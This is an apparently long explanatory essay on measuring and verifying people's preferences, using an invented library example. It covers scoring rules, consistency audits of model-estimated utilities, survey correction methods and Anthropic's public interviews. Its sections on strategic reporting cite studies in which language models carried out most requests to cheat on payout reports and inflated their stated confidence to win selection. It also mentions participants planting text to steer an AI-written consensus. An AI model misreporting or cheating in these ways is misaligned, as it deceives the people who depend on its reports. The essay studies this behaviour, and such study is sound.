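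The interviewer can at least ask for details. If Ben invents a need, he also has to invent when it last arose and what he did about it, and keep his answers consistent. *Better Together* (2025) offers some evidence from recruitment that probing can expose exaggeration. AI interviewers questioned job candidates about programming skills, and the researchers flagged candidates who listed a skill on their résumé but seemed unfamiliar with it. Less experienced candidates exaggerated more often.

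A preference is harder to test than a skill, because questions about how much Ben minds have no wrong answers. The interviewer can still check related facts. For example, if Ben claims to rely on the library when no staff are there, the library could check when he visits.

Probing will probably help less if Ben lets his own AI answer, since it can invent consistent details as easily as he can remember real ones. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) cites job applicants on Reddit who describe letting AI answer for them in AI interviews, including one who suggests that people "just let AI talk to AI".

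Better writing can also change results without changing the facts. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites evidence that people in the United States increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints about financial companies. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), language models can make complaints clearer and more professional, and so more likely to win relief. Some of that is welcome because it helps people who have a good case but write badly. A library that scores testimony for intensity would have trouble telling this help apart from exaggeration.

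People can also use AI to produce more testimony. According to a Los Angeles Times story republished by GovTech, an AI-powered advocacy platform generated more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. The air-quality board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) adds that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the comments. It is unclear whether the comments decided the vote, but under the sum rule a few hundred invented users would easily change the totals more than Ben could by exaggerating.

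Participants can also write testimony to manipulate the model that reads it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes attacks in which participants insert text into their opinions to push an AI-written consensus statement towards their side.

### Rewarding honest words

For some kinds of report, a scoring formula can give people the best expected score when they report honestly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain, and the score is 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, and reporting 1 earns 0.70. A formula under which people expect to score best by stating what they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

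Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, apply the idea to written text. Their test used reviews that students wrote of each other's homework:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of similar homework and lists the points they raise, such as whether a proof is complete.
2. For each point, it records whether a review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. A proper scoring rule compares the student's record with the instructor's.

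The scores matched students' overall grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did. So the method seems to identify good reviews, but the test doesn't show whether students become more honest when they know about the scoring.

Ben's case has no equivalent of the instructor's review, because nobody has a correct account of how much he minds. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) prove that a platform can keep its contributors honest by giving more weight to those who turn out to be accurate. Their method has the same limit, since it needs a way to check accuracy. In their example, contributors report on road traffic, and sensors later confirm the actual conditions.

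Peer prediction does not need a known truth because it compares one person's text with other people's (*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, 2025). Wu and Hartline describe a version by Lu and colleagues in which a language model treats each review as a forecast of what another reviewer wrote, and scores the forecast. This version was meant to distinguish human reviews from those written by GPT.

This makes sense for two people who have read the same paper. But Ana's interview contains little information about how much Ben minds, even if both are honest. A simpler scheme that rewarded agreement would do harm, because people with unusual needs would learn to hide them.

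### What people do when it pays to misreport

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people overstate their preferences more to an AI interviewer than to a human one. The closest evidence comes from job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 people in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess them using either an AI or a person. On a 7-point scale, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

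People apparently believed an AI values analysis over feeling. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when participants first imagined an AI that understood emotions well. So the library can't assume everyone will exaggerate in the same direction. Someone who expects the interviewer to reward distress may exaggerate theirs, while someone who thinks a machine ignores feelings may leave out how upset they are. A clear explanation of how the model turns answers into numbers might reduce this guesswork, but Ben could also use it to exaggerate effectively.

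People misreport more readily when a machine does it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people in the United States according to the die rolls they reported, with a cent for a 1 and six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the task to a simple program:

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Honest participants |
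|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A program, with an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| A program, trained on examples the person chose | About 50% |
| A program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without having to state the lie. Telling an AI assistant to "make the strongest case for me" may feel comfortable for the same reason.

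In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. Across this task and one about taxes, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. An explicit ban placed right after the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but the library can't add one if Ben's assistant belongs to Ben.

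### What AI agents do

Recent tests examine what language models do when they could gain from misreporting. The results depend heavily on the model and the setting. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small models from Meta under the same rules, which made a truthful bid the best strategy. One bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, but its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged close to 90, which looks more like error than deliberate misreporting.

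In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models rank their preferences under rules like those that assign pupils to schools. The models' rankings were truthful substantially more often than people's had been in similar experiments. But they weren't always more truthful under a rule where lying can't help than under one where it can, so the incentives may have had little effect on how truthful they were.

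In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models acted as advisers, reporting a number to someone whose interests differed from theirs. By default they added a fixed amount, equal to their own bias, to the true number, so a listener who knew the pattern could subtract it. The stronger models could work out the vaguer messages that game theory recommends, but sending them would usually have left the models worse off, so the test can't show what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

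*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of exaggeration. Groups of six agents reported how confident they were in their own contributions, and a coordinator selected the two most confident. When the agents' payoff depended on being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a 0 to 1 scale, than when they were asked again neutrally. About 96 percent of the agents that could cross the cutoff for selection by exaggerating did so.

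Adding a proper scoring rule cut the rise to 0.070, but 52 percent still crossed, because a small lie lowers the score very little and can still win selection. Under a quadratic score, overstating by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, so lying is worthwhile whenever selection is worth more than that. Ben benefits from his false 7 for the same reason, since the two extra points change the winner.

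Zhou and colleagues then cancelled the benefit of being selected and gave the agents a tool that calculated their payoffs. With accuracy scoring as well, only 2.1 percent crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3 percent when agents had the same tool and scoring but kept the benefit. Adding a charge for harm to others, like the one Ben would pay, lowered the 2.1 percent to 0.8 percent. However, these agents were reporting confidence in something an auditor could later check, and the designers knew exactly what selection was worth to them.

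A library would know neither of those things about Ben. Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders were honest with the auction proxies they tested. A library that accepted testimony from users' own assistants would need both the users and their assistants to be honest. If Ana's assistant reported her true numbers and Ben's inflated his, the decision would depend partly on which product each of them used.

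## Checking the numbers when no true value can be observed

The library can check whether Ben really visits when no staff are there, but no record exists that could confirm his utility of 5 for answers with a warning (B). The library can only test what else should be true if the 5 is right. For example, if B is worth 5 to Ben and referral to staff (C) is worth 9, he should choose B over an even chance of C. Such tests can expose a wrong number, but a number that passes them may still be wrong.

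| Check | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | One set of utilities could explain all the answers, though it may be the wrong set | At least one way of asking gives wrong utilities |
| Held-out choices | The utilities predict choices like the ones tested | The utilities are wrong, or the person chooses erratically |
| Agreement between methods | The number doesn't depend on one method, unless the methods share a bias | At least one method measures something else |
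| Repeat interviews | The answer is stable | The answer is noisy, or the person has changed their mind |
| Review by the person | The person accepts the number, perhaps too easily | The person sees a mistake, or wants a different result |
| Known-group comparisons | The numbers reflect an expected difference, or a stereotype | The numbers miss the difference, or the expectation was wrong |

### Do the answers fit one set of utilities?

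Ford and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, tested whether the numbers that language models assign on a person's behalf are consistent with each other. They wrote nine short descriptions of someone's preferences, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. A model read one description and then estimated either the most this person would pay for one item (an item question) or the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers (an offer question).

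Six models each answered 60 item questions and 240 offer questions 15 times, always in a fresh conversation, which gave 27,000 answers. Averaging 15 answers reduces random variation, so any large disagreement that remains probably comes from how the questions were asked.

The two kinds of question should agree because an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. Suppose a model values hotel room X at $400 and room Y at $350. X costs $300 and Y costs $200, so the person would come out $100 ahead with X and $150 ahead with Y. Y's advantage should be

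(350 − 200) − (400 − 300) = $50.

But when the model compares the two offers directly, the result is −$20, meaning Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X. The two results are $70 apart, or 28 percent of the average price of $250. A program using the item values would book Y, while one using the direct comparison would book X.

In the audit, the two ways of asking disagreed by more than chance would explain in 41.7 to 87.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The preferred offer clearly changed with the way of asking in one to six of the 48 pairs of offers (2.1 to 12.5 percent). Claude Opus 4.8 had six reversals, the most of any model.

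A joint test checked all the answers about one description together. It gave the items the values that best fitted the answers, measured the typical remaining error, and compared it with the error that random variation alone would produce. Each model had nine of these tests. For every model, the results rejected the joint claim that all nine sets of answers were self-consistent. Five models failed all nine tests and Qwen failed four.

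| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The table shows the error left after the best fit, as a share of the average price. Qwen's errors were among the largest, so its better record on the nine tests doesn't mean it was more consistent. Its answers presumably varied more from call to call, which makes a real disagreement harder to tell from noise.

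The hotel test was harder than the flight test, which may be part of why its figures look alarming. It combined three star ratings with three prices, so some offers were absurd, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night. The fit could also adjust only three values for 23 hotel questions, compared with 19 values for 38 flight questions, so it could account for less of the disagreement.

Ford and colleagues also split comparisons between two offers into steps that passed through an offer in between. The answers for the steps should add up to the direct answer, but in 6.2 to 68.8 percent of comparisons they didn't, though the gaps were usually smaller and rarely reversed a choice. In a side test on four such paths, finer steps widened the gaps. GPT-OSS 120B's average gap grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with sixteen.

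No people took part, so the audit tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they match what people want. A model that valued every hotel room at $300 could pass perfectly and still be useless. A failure doesn't show which of the two answers is closer to what the person wants. People are inconsistent too, like the gamblers who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, and nobody has yet asked people these 300 questions to see if models do worse. The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price. That assumption would fail for someone on a tight budget at $1,000 a night, which might explain part of the hotel result.

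The library could run a small version of this audit. If the model estimates Ben's gap between direct answers (A) and B at 4 points and between B and C at 4 points, a separate question about A and C should give 8. If it gives 5, the interviewer has a reason to ask Ben another trade-off question.

### Choices kept out of the calculation

The library can also set aside some of Ben's answers and check whether his utilities predict them. Simple choices between two options test only the order of his utilities, so they can't distinguish utilities of 1, 5 and 9 from 1, 2 and 9. A gamble can. Offered a one-in-three chance of C and no assistant otherwise, Ben should keep B if it is worth 5 to him but take the gamble if B is worth 2.

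Good predictions may also reflect what people in general like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual, and then scored 29,347 responses. Information about the individual improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's tastes improved them by 1.11. The library should therefore compare Ben's utilities with a version that gives every user the same numbers. If his own numbers predict no better, passing the check is little evidence that they capture what Ben in particular cares about.

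Utilities that predict one kind of choice may not predict another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' own choices between outcomes. The utilities predicted 94 percent of the held-out choices, yet the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. Adjusting a prompt until it passes a check on individual-level agreement can also make the spread of answers across the whole group less realistic, according to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026).

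A broader check is to compare different methods. Ben's ratings should agree with the gambles he would take and the number of days he would wait. If they don't, one of the measures may be bad, and Ben may still know how much he cares about each option. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people who said a quality mattered to them gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to responses that did well on a text measure meant to capture the same quality. Agreement is more convincing when the methods have little in common, because two prompts to one model may lead to the same mistake.

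### Asking again

Interviewing the same person again a few weeks later shows how much a number changes without any obvious cause. The change can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 44 cases in which a person scored the same chatbot response to the same prompt twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had searched for gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how common such gaps are.

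People who remember their first answer may just repeat it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which asked participants to choose between two patients, hid six repeated cases among 60 in each session and shuffled how the details appeared. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated cases both within and between sessions, which helps to distinguish noise from a change of mind. If someone's answers differ within an hour, that is probably noise, but if they are steady in each session and differ between sessions, the person may have changed their mind. Few people will put up with many repeats. Only 132 of that study's 1,410 participants completed all five sessions.

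Running the model again doesn't show whether Ben would give the same answer if asked again. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations of 200 people twice, the two runs matched on 96 percent of survey answers, while the people's own answers had matched on 80 percent when they were asked twice. In economic games the figures were 89 and 53 percent. A simulation this consistent can still be wrong, and its consistency hides how uncertain the person's own answer is.

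Even without a true value to compare against, it is worth checking whether a model's answers are consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that 23 of 31 models repeated their answers at least as reliably as people do. On a measure where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.78 and the worst model scored 0.52. Rewording the prompt is a stricter test than repeating it, because a number that changes with the wording reflects the wording as well as the person. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends both tests, even when the model is on its least random setting.

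### Letting Ben judge his own numbers

Ben's approval of his numbers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because people often accept a choice they didn't make as their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed 91 percent of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. They may have missed so many because they didn't care much about the responses. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral attitudes.

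This makes it hard to interpret a result from Kirk and colleagues, who showed 530 people their own writing on how AI should behave, from about 22 months earlier. About 92 percent agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their views may have been stable, or the participants may have been ready to accept anything that sounded like them.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested a review of numbers more directly. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for about a month, and a model used the chats to predict their answers to a questionnaire about values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The predictions matched 30.1 percent of the answers exactly and came within one point on 63.6 percent. A random guess would come within one point a third to a half of the time. Participants then saw two charts of their values without knowing where each came from, and 75 percent preferred the one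 based on their own questionnaire.

The model's explanations swayed some people. One man had given national security a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. But the model was sometimes right. One woman realised that she had misread several questions.

The library should therefore let Ben judge the numbers before he sees any reasons for them. It could show him two unlabelled sets, his own and one with B and C swapped, and ask which is his. If he can't tell, his approval is little evidence that the numbers are right.

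Ben should be able to do more than approve the number. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a model had inferred from their ChatGPT histories, and they wanted controls ranging from correcting an inference to preventing it or restricting its use. A review also gives Ben another chance to exaggerate, so the library should keep both the original number and his correction.

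### Groups that ought to differ

Some differences between groups are safe to expect. Users who come in when no staff are there should, on average, value direct answers more than users who come at midday. If the model's numbers show no such difference, the library should look for a mistake.

If they do show it, the model may be drawing on accurate information about the two groups or on a stereotype. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where the human studies had found none. So the library should also compare two groups that are not expected to differ, such as users who borrow crime novels and users who borrow romances.

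Small errors can distort group comparisons if they differ by group. If the model's ratings of A are half a point too high for older users and half a point too low for younger ones, the average error may be zero, but the gap between the groups is wrong by a full point. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which predictions that were 90 percent accurate still biased an estimate by about 30 percent.

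### Correcting many predictions with a few interviews

When a model has filled in values for hundreds of people, the library can correct the average with the errors it finds in a small random sample of interviews, as it did earlier for A. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, named this method and showed how to give the result a margin of error. The 95 percent margin is

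± 1.96 × √(s²ₑ/n + s²ₚ/N),

where n is the number of people interviewed, N is the number with predictions, sₑ is the standard deviation of the errors and sₚ that of the predictions. Suppose users' real values for A have a standard deviation of 3, the errors 2.5 and the predictions 1.5. With 30 interviews and 300 predictions, the margin is about 0.91 points. The interviews alone would give 1.07. (This treats the two groups as separate samples, which is close enough here.)

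The method works even with a poor model, but the sample has to represent the same population as the predictions, and the model must not have learned from the sample's answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for training and correction makes the margin too small. If the library puts its 30 interviews into the model's prompt, it needs other interviews for the correction.

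Bad predictions can widen the margin. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3.5, the margin would grow to about 1.3, and the library would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. When λ is 0, the predictions have no effect, and when it is 1, the result is the ordinary correction.

So far, adding language model predictions to real survey answers has improved estimates only slightly. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four small models on questions about diet, the economy and politics. Averages from the models alone were 35 to 86 percent off, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers and a well-chosen weight cut the error to about 3 to 5 percent. But nearly all of that accuracy came from the real answers, since the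 predictions improved precision only as much as one to seven more real answers would have.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found much the same for 83 questions from two large American surveys. For estimating averages, adding language models' predictions helped as much as surveying less than 3 percent more people, while adding predictions from statistical models trained on real survey answers helped as much as surveying about 7 to 12 percent more. The case for a language model is stronger when a question is new and there are few past answers to train a statistical model on, as when a library asks about an assistant it hasn't installed. In predicting people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers.

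To choose between A and B under the sum rule, the library should correct the average gap between them. If A leads by 0.3 points per person with a margin of 0.9, the total gap for 300 users could be anything from 180 points in B's favour to 360 in A's, so the data don't settle the choice. For the Nash product, the library should instead correct the average logarithm of the utilities, because the option with the largest product also has the largest average logarithm. This works only if everyone gains something from each option, since zero has no logarithm.

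### When the person can't be asked

Most of these checks need someone who can answer questions. For a user with advanced dementia, old letters or remarks to family can serve as held-out answers. For a toddler, the library can watch what the child goes back to, but no similar evidence exists for people who haven't been born.

When no true value can be observed, the library can still check whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, whether they change when the prompt is reworded, whether several models agree, and whether groups differ as expected. But these checks mainly test the model, and a model could pass all of them with made-up preferences.

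The library could also test its method on people who can answer, by withholding their interviews from the model and predicting what they said. This is worth doing, but Hullman and colleagues argue that success with one set of people and questions can't guarantee success with another. The model's errors may depend on whatever makes future users different. Testing on past data, such as predicting today's users' answers from a ten-year-old survey, is also less reliable because the model's training text probably covers those ten years and may include information about how things turned out.

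### How large an error would change the decision?

A sensitivity check asks how far each number would have to move before a different option won. It needs no further answers from anyone, so it works for every kind of missing person. With the library's original numbers, A wins under the sum rule and B wins under the Nash product rule:

| Number | Recorded value | Sum rule switches to B if it is | Nash product rule switches to A if it is |
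|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's A | 10 | below 9 | never (it would have to exceed 25) |
| Ana's B | 6 | above 7 | below 2.4 |
| Ben's A | 1 | never (0 gives a tie) | above 2.5 |
| Ben's B | 5 | above 6 | below 2 |
| Chen's A | 6 | below 5 | never (it would have to exceed 15) |
| Chen's B | 5 | above 6 | below 2 |

Under the Nash product rule, the decision is most sensitive to an error in Ben's value of 1 for A. If the true value were above 2.5, an error of more than 1.5 points, A's product would exceed B's 150. The average error in the test by Fish and colleagues was about 1.55 points on this scale, so if a model had predicted Ben's 1, an average error in the wrong direction would be enough to change the decision.

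Ben's number matters so much because it is small. Raising it from 1 to 2.5 multiplies A's product by 2.5, while adding the same 1.5 points to Chen's 6 would raise the product by only a quarter. Under this rule, the library should check the lowest numbers most carefully.

Several numbers can also be wrong at once. Suppose only Chen's values are predictions, with independent, bell-shaped errors that average 1.55 points in size. Based on the true values, A then has about a 64 percent chance of beating B under the sum rule, while B has about a 93 percent chance of beating A under the Nash product rule.

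### What to report beside Chen's 6

Anyone who uses an imputed number should be able to see how it arose and how much depends on it. With invented test results, the entry for Chen's value for A might look like this:

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A named model and version predicted it from Chen's borrowing record. Chen stated nothing. |
| Likely range | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Average error on users who could answer | 1.6 points, against 1.9 for giving everyone the same number |
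| Stability | 4 to 7 across five wordings and two models |
| Review | Chen has not seen it |
| Effect on the decision | Under the sum rule, B wins if the true value is below 5. Under the Nash product rule, no value on the scale makes A win. |

The likely range includes values below 5, so this prediction isn't enough to decide between A and B under the sum rule. Nobody could know that if the library published only the predicted value of 6.

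## Chatbot interviews about how AI systems should behave

AI companies face a much larger version of the library's question each time they release a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a long document, called a constitution, about how its models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar one called the Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public for their views, and Anthropic has had Claude conduct interviews. Some of these projects led to changes in a model or its rules, but few recorded how much people cared.

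### The first 1,250 interviews

Anthropic (2025) tried out its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 people from crowdwork platforms who all had another main job. The group consisted of 1,000 people in a mix of occupations, 125 in creative work and 125 scientists. The tool is a version of Claude with special instructions, and it works in three stages:

1. **Planning.** Claude drafts questions from the researchers' goals and their hypotheses about each group, and the researchers edit the draft.
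2. **Interviewing.** Claude talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its follow-up questions.
3. **Analysis.** Claude and a researcher search the transcripts for answers to the research questions. Another AI tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each one.

Claude asked people how they used AI at work and what role they wanted it to have. Anthropic also classified how intensely each interview expressed emotions such as satisfaction, worry and frustration. Visual artists, for instance, seemed both highly satisfied and unusually worried. But these scores don't show which kind of AI an artist would prefer, or what they would give up to have it. The scores may also depend on how forcefully someone talks, which made Dana and Eli's equal preferences look unequal.

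Anthropic could compare one interview result with users' behaviour. Among participants, 65 percent said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35 percent said it mainly did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47 and 49 percent. The gap is a reason for caution about what people tell an interviewer, but the two analyses covered different people, so it doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits.

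### 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, using 70 languages.

Claude asked everyone what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Between these main questions, Claude wrote follow-ups based on each person's answers.

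Claude then sorted the answers, putting each person's main wish into one category but allowing several categories for their concerns. The largest category of wishes was "professional excellence", at 18.8 percent, and the smallest was "creative expression", at 5.6 percent.

These percentages show how many people hold each wish, not how much they care about it. One software engineer in Poland hopes AI will help find a cure for a daughter's neural disorder, and says this matters more than anything else. That answer counts as one person in the category "societal transformation", the same as a mild wish for cleaner energy. Each person is also counted in only one category, which leaves out their other wishes. Learning was the main wish of 8.4 percent of people, but 33 percent mentioned it as a benefit somewhere in the interview.

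People raised 2.3 concerns on average, most often that AI is unreliable (26.7 percent). That percentage depends on the coding rule. When Claude searched whole interviews for people who said that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, it found 37 percent.

The closest thing to a measure of how much people cared was a score from 1 to 7 for each person's overall attitude to AI, and 67 percent had a positive attitude. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted this score better than any other concern, which Anthropic suggests makes it the most salient one. That may be right, but people who already dislike AI may also be more likely to mention jobs.

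### How much depends on the coder

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives an idea of how much two coders can differ on similar material. It analysed 1,500 short written answers about how an AI model should behave, from people in 75 countries. The answers came from the survey whose participants Kirk and colleagues questioned again two years later.

They first let a language model build its own list of categories as it read, but the categories became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. They then switched to a fixed list of values and marked whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or was unclear. To measure agreement between coders, they used Cohen's kappa:

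κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two coders agree on 90 percent of answers, but would agree on 80 percent by chance because few people mention the value. Their agreement is 10 points above chance, out of a possible 20, so kappa is 0.5. The two human coders in the study scored 0.49 on a sample of the answers. One of them and a language model scored 0.51 on the full set, but that person had already seen the model's results.

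At this level of agreement between coders, broad patterns can still be real, but small differences mean little. In Anthropic's interviews, "personal transformation" (13.7 percent) and "life management" (13.5 percent) might well rank in the opposite order with a different coder.

People whose answers fall in the same category can also disagree. Truthfulness was requested by 49 percent of people, and no other value was requested by more than a quarter, but some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A library could apply that distinction by having its assistant refer medical questions to staff unless a user asks it to answer them.

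### Work or family?

Many people in Anthropic's interviews began by talking about productivity. Claude then asked what they hoped it would make possible, and some said they wanted more time with their families or for hobbies. Anthropic describes people who wanted to automate emails as really wanting time with their families. In the final count, 11.1 percent of people mainly wanted AI to free up time.

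On one reading, the follow-up questions brought out something a survey would have missed. Few people value automated emails for their own sake, so asking what someone would do with the saved time is a sensible way to find out why they want the automation. A worker in Colombia described cooking with a parent one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks, which sounds like a real memory.

The other reading is that Claude steered people towards the answer. Asking about the deeper hope behind a wish assumes that there is one, and "my family" is an answer that almost anyone can give and feel good about. Someone who enjoys their job and wants to do it better may find it awkward to say so after being asked what the time is really for. The experiments on interviewer influence give some reason to worry about this, since people's answers shifted even after conversations with models that did not recommend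 anything.

One participant published a full transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. After the participant said that small tasks kept them from deeper work, Claude asked, "what does that free you up to actually do?" The question implied that AI would free the participant to do something else, but they answered by talking about how they wanted to work, not about family. They wanted to be like a symphony conductor, directing the work without playing every instrument. Claude called this "a powerful image" and repeated it in several later replies, which could have made the participant more attached to that view. Three months later, the participant reread the transcript and was surprised at how little their views had changed. The interview therefore probably recorded a settled view, though the participant had just reread their own words when they made that comparison.

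Both readings could be true of different people. To distinguish between them, Anthropic could adapt the test suggested for the library's two interviewers. It would ask a random half of participants what the saved time would let them achieve at work and the other half what it would let them do outside work, then check whether the two groups' answers converged a week later. The result matters because Anthropic has concluded from the interviews that most people want AI to help them live better and not simply work faster, and it planned its next interviews around wellbeing.

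### A survey with fixed answers

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI, for the first Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025, and Anthropic weighted the results to match the population. People chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. They also marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.

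Forty-eight percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64 percent worried about job losses. Anthropic found broad agreement across party, region and education, and says that people who disagreed did so "largely only in the intensity" of their views. If so, counting who holds each view misses most of the disagreement. Nearly everyone might want both new medicines and secure jobs, but whether they would support a policy that trades one for the other depends on how much they want each.

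Unlike the interviews, the survey gave people a scale for intensity, but the headline figures leave out most of that detail because they count anyone who chose 2 or higher as worried. If everyone in one state chose 2 and everyone in another chose 5, both states would be reported as 100 percent worried. The scale also doesn't measure what people would give up to prevent a harm.

The survey's 64 percent can't be compared directly with the 22.3 percent of Claude users who raised jobs and the economy:

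| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Claude users worldwide who accepted an invitation | A weighted sample of Americans |
| How concerns came up | People had to think of them | People saw a list |
| Who counts as concerned | Anyone whose answer Claude put in the category | Anyone who chose 2 or higher out of 5 |

The gap between the interviews and the survey is probably mostly due to how people were asked. Among North Americans in the interviews, 24.6 percent raised jobs and the economy, so location explains little of the gap. In the survey, 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day worried about job losses, so experience with AI explains only part of it. Claude users may differ from other AI users, but that is unlikely to explain the remaining 30 points.

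The questions about hopes also differed. The interviews asked people what AI could do for them, which invites personal wishes, so it isn't surprising that only 9.4 percent mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty. Anthropic points out that hopes and fears aren't comparable even within the survey, because people could choose only three hopes but any number of fears.

### Turning answers into rules

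A list of wishes doesn't tell a model what to do, so researchers have tried several ways to turn public input into written principles.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed moral graph elicitation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot asks someone how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and then asks about the value behind that answer. It summarises the value on a card. Participants later compare pairs of cards and say whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser in that situation. These judgements link the cards into a graph, in which the values that people consider wisest rank highest.

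In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. The method can find agreement between people who give opposing answers. But it records which values people think are wiser, not how much anyone has at stake, so a value that matters desperately to a few people gets no extra weight.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) start from reasons people have already written down. One of their examples shows why a choice without a stated reason is hard to interpret. A user types a nonsense sentence, and two chatbots ask for clarification. An annotator preferred the longer reply. A program might infer that the annotator wanted more detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

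Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites people's reasons, and their general statements about how AI should behave, as candidate principles.
2. A program groups similar candidates.
3. The model summarises the most typical candidates in each group.
4. The program scores the summaries and keeps the best ones.

Principles that come from reasons score well if they predict people's choices, while those that come from general statements score well if the statements closely resemble each other. The second score doesn't show how many people support a principle or how much they care about it.

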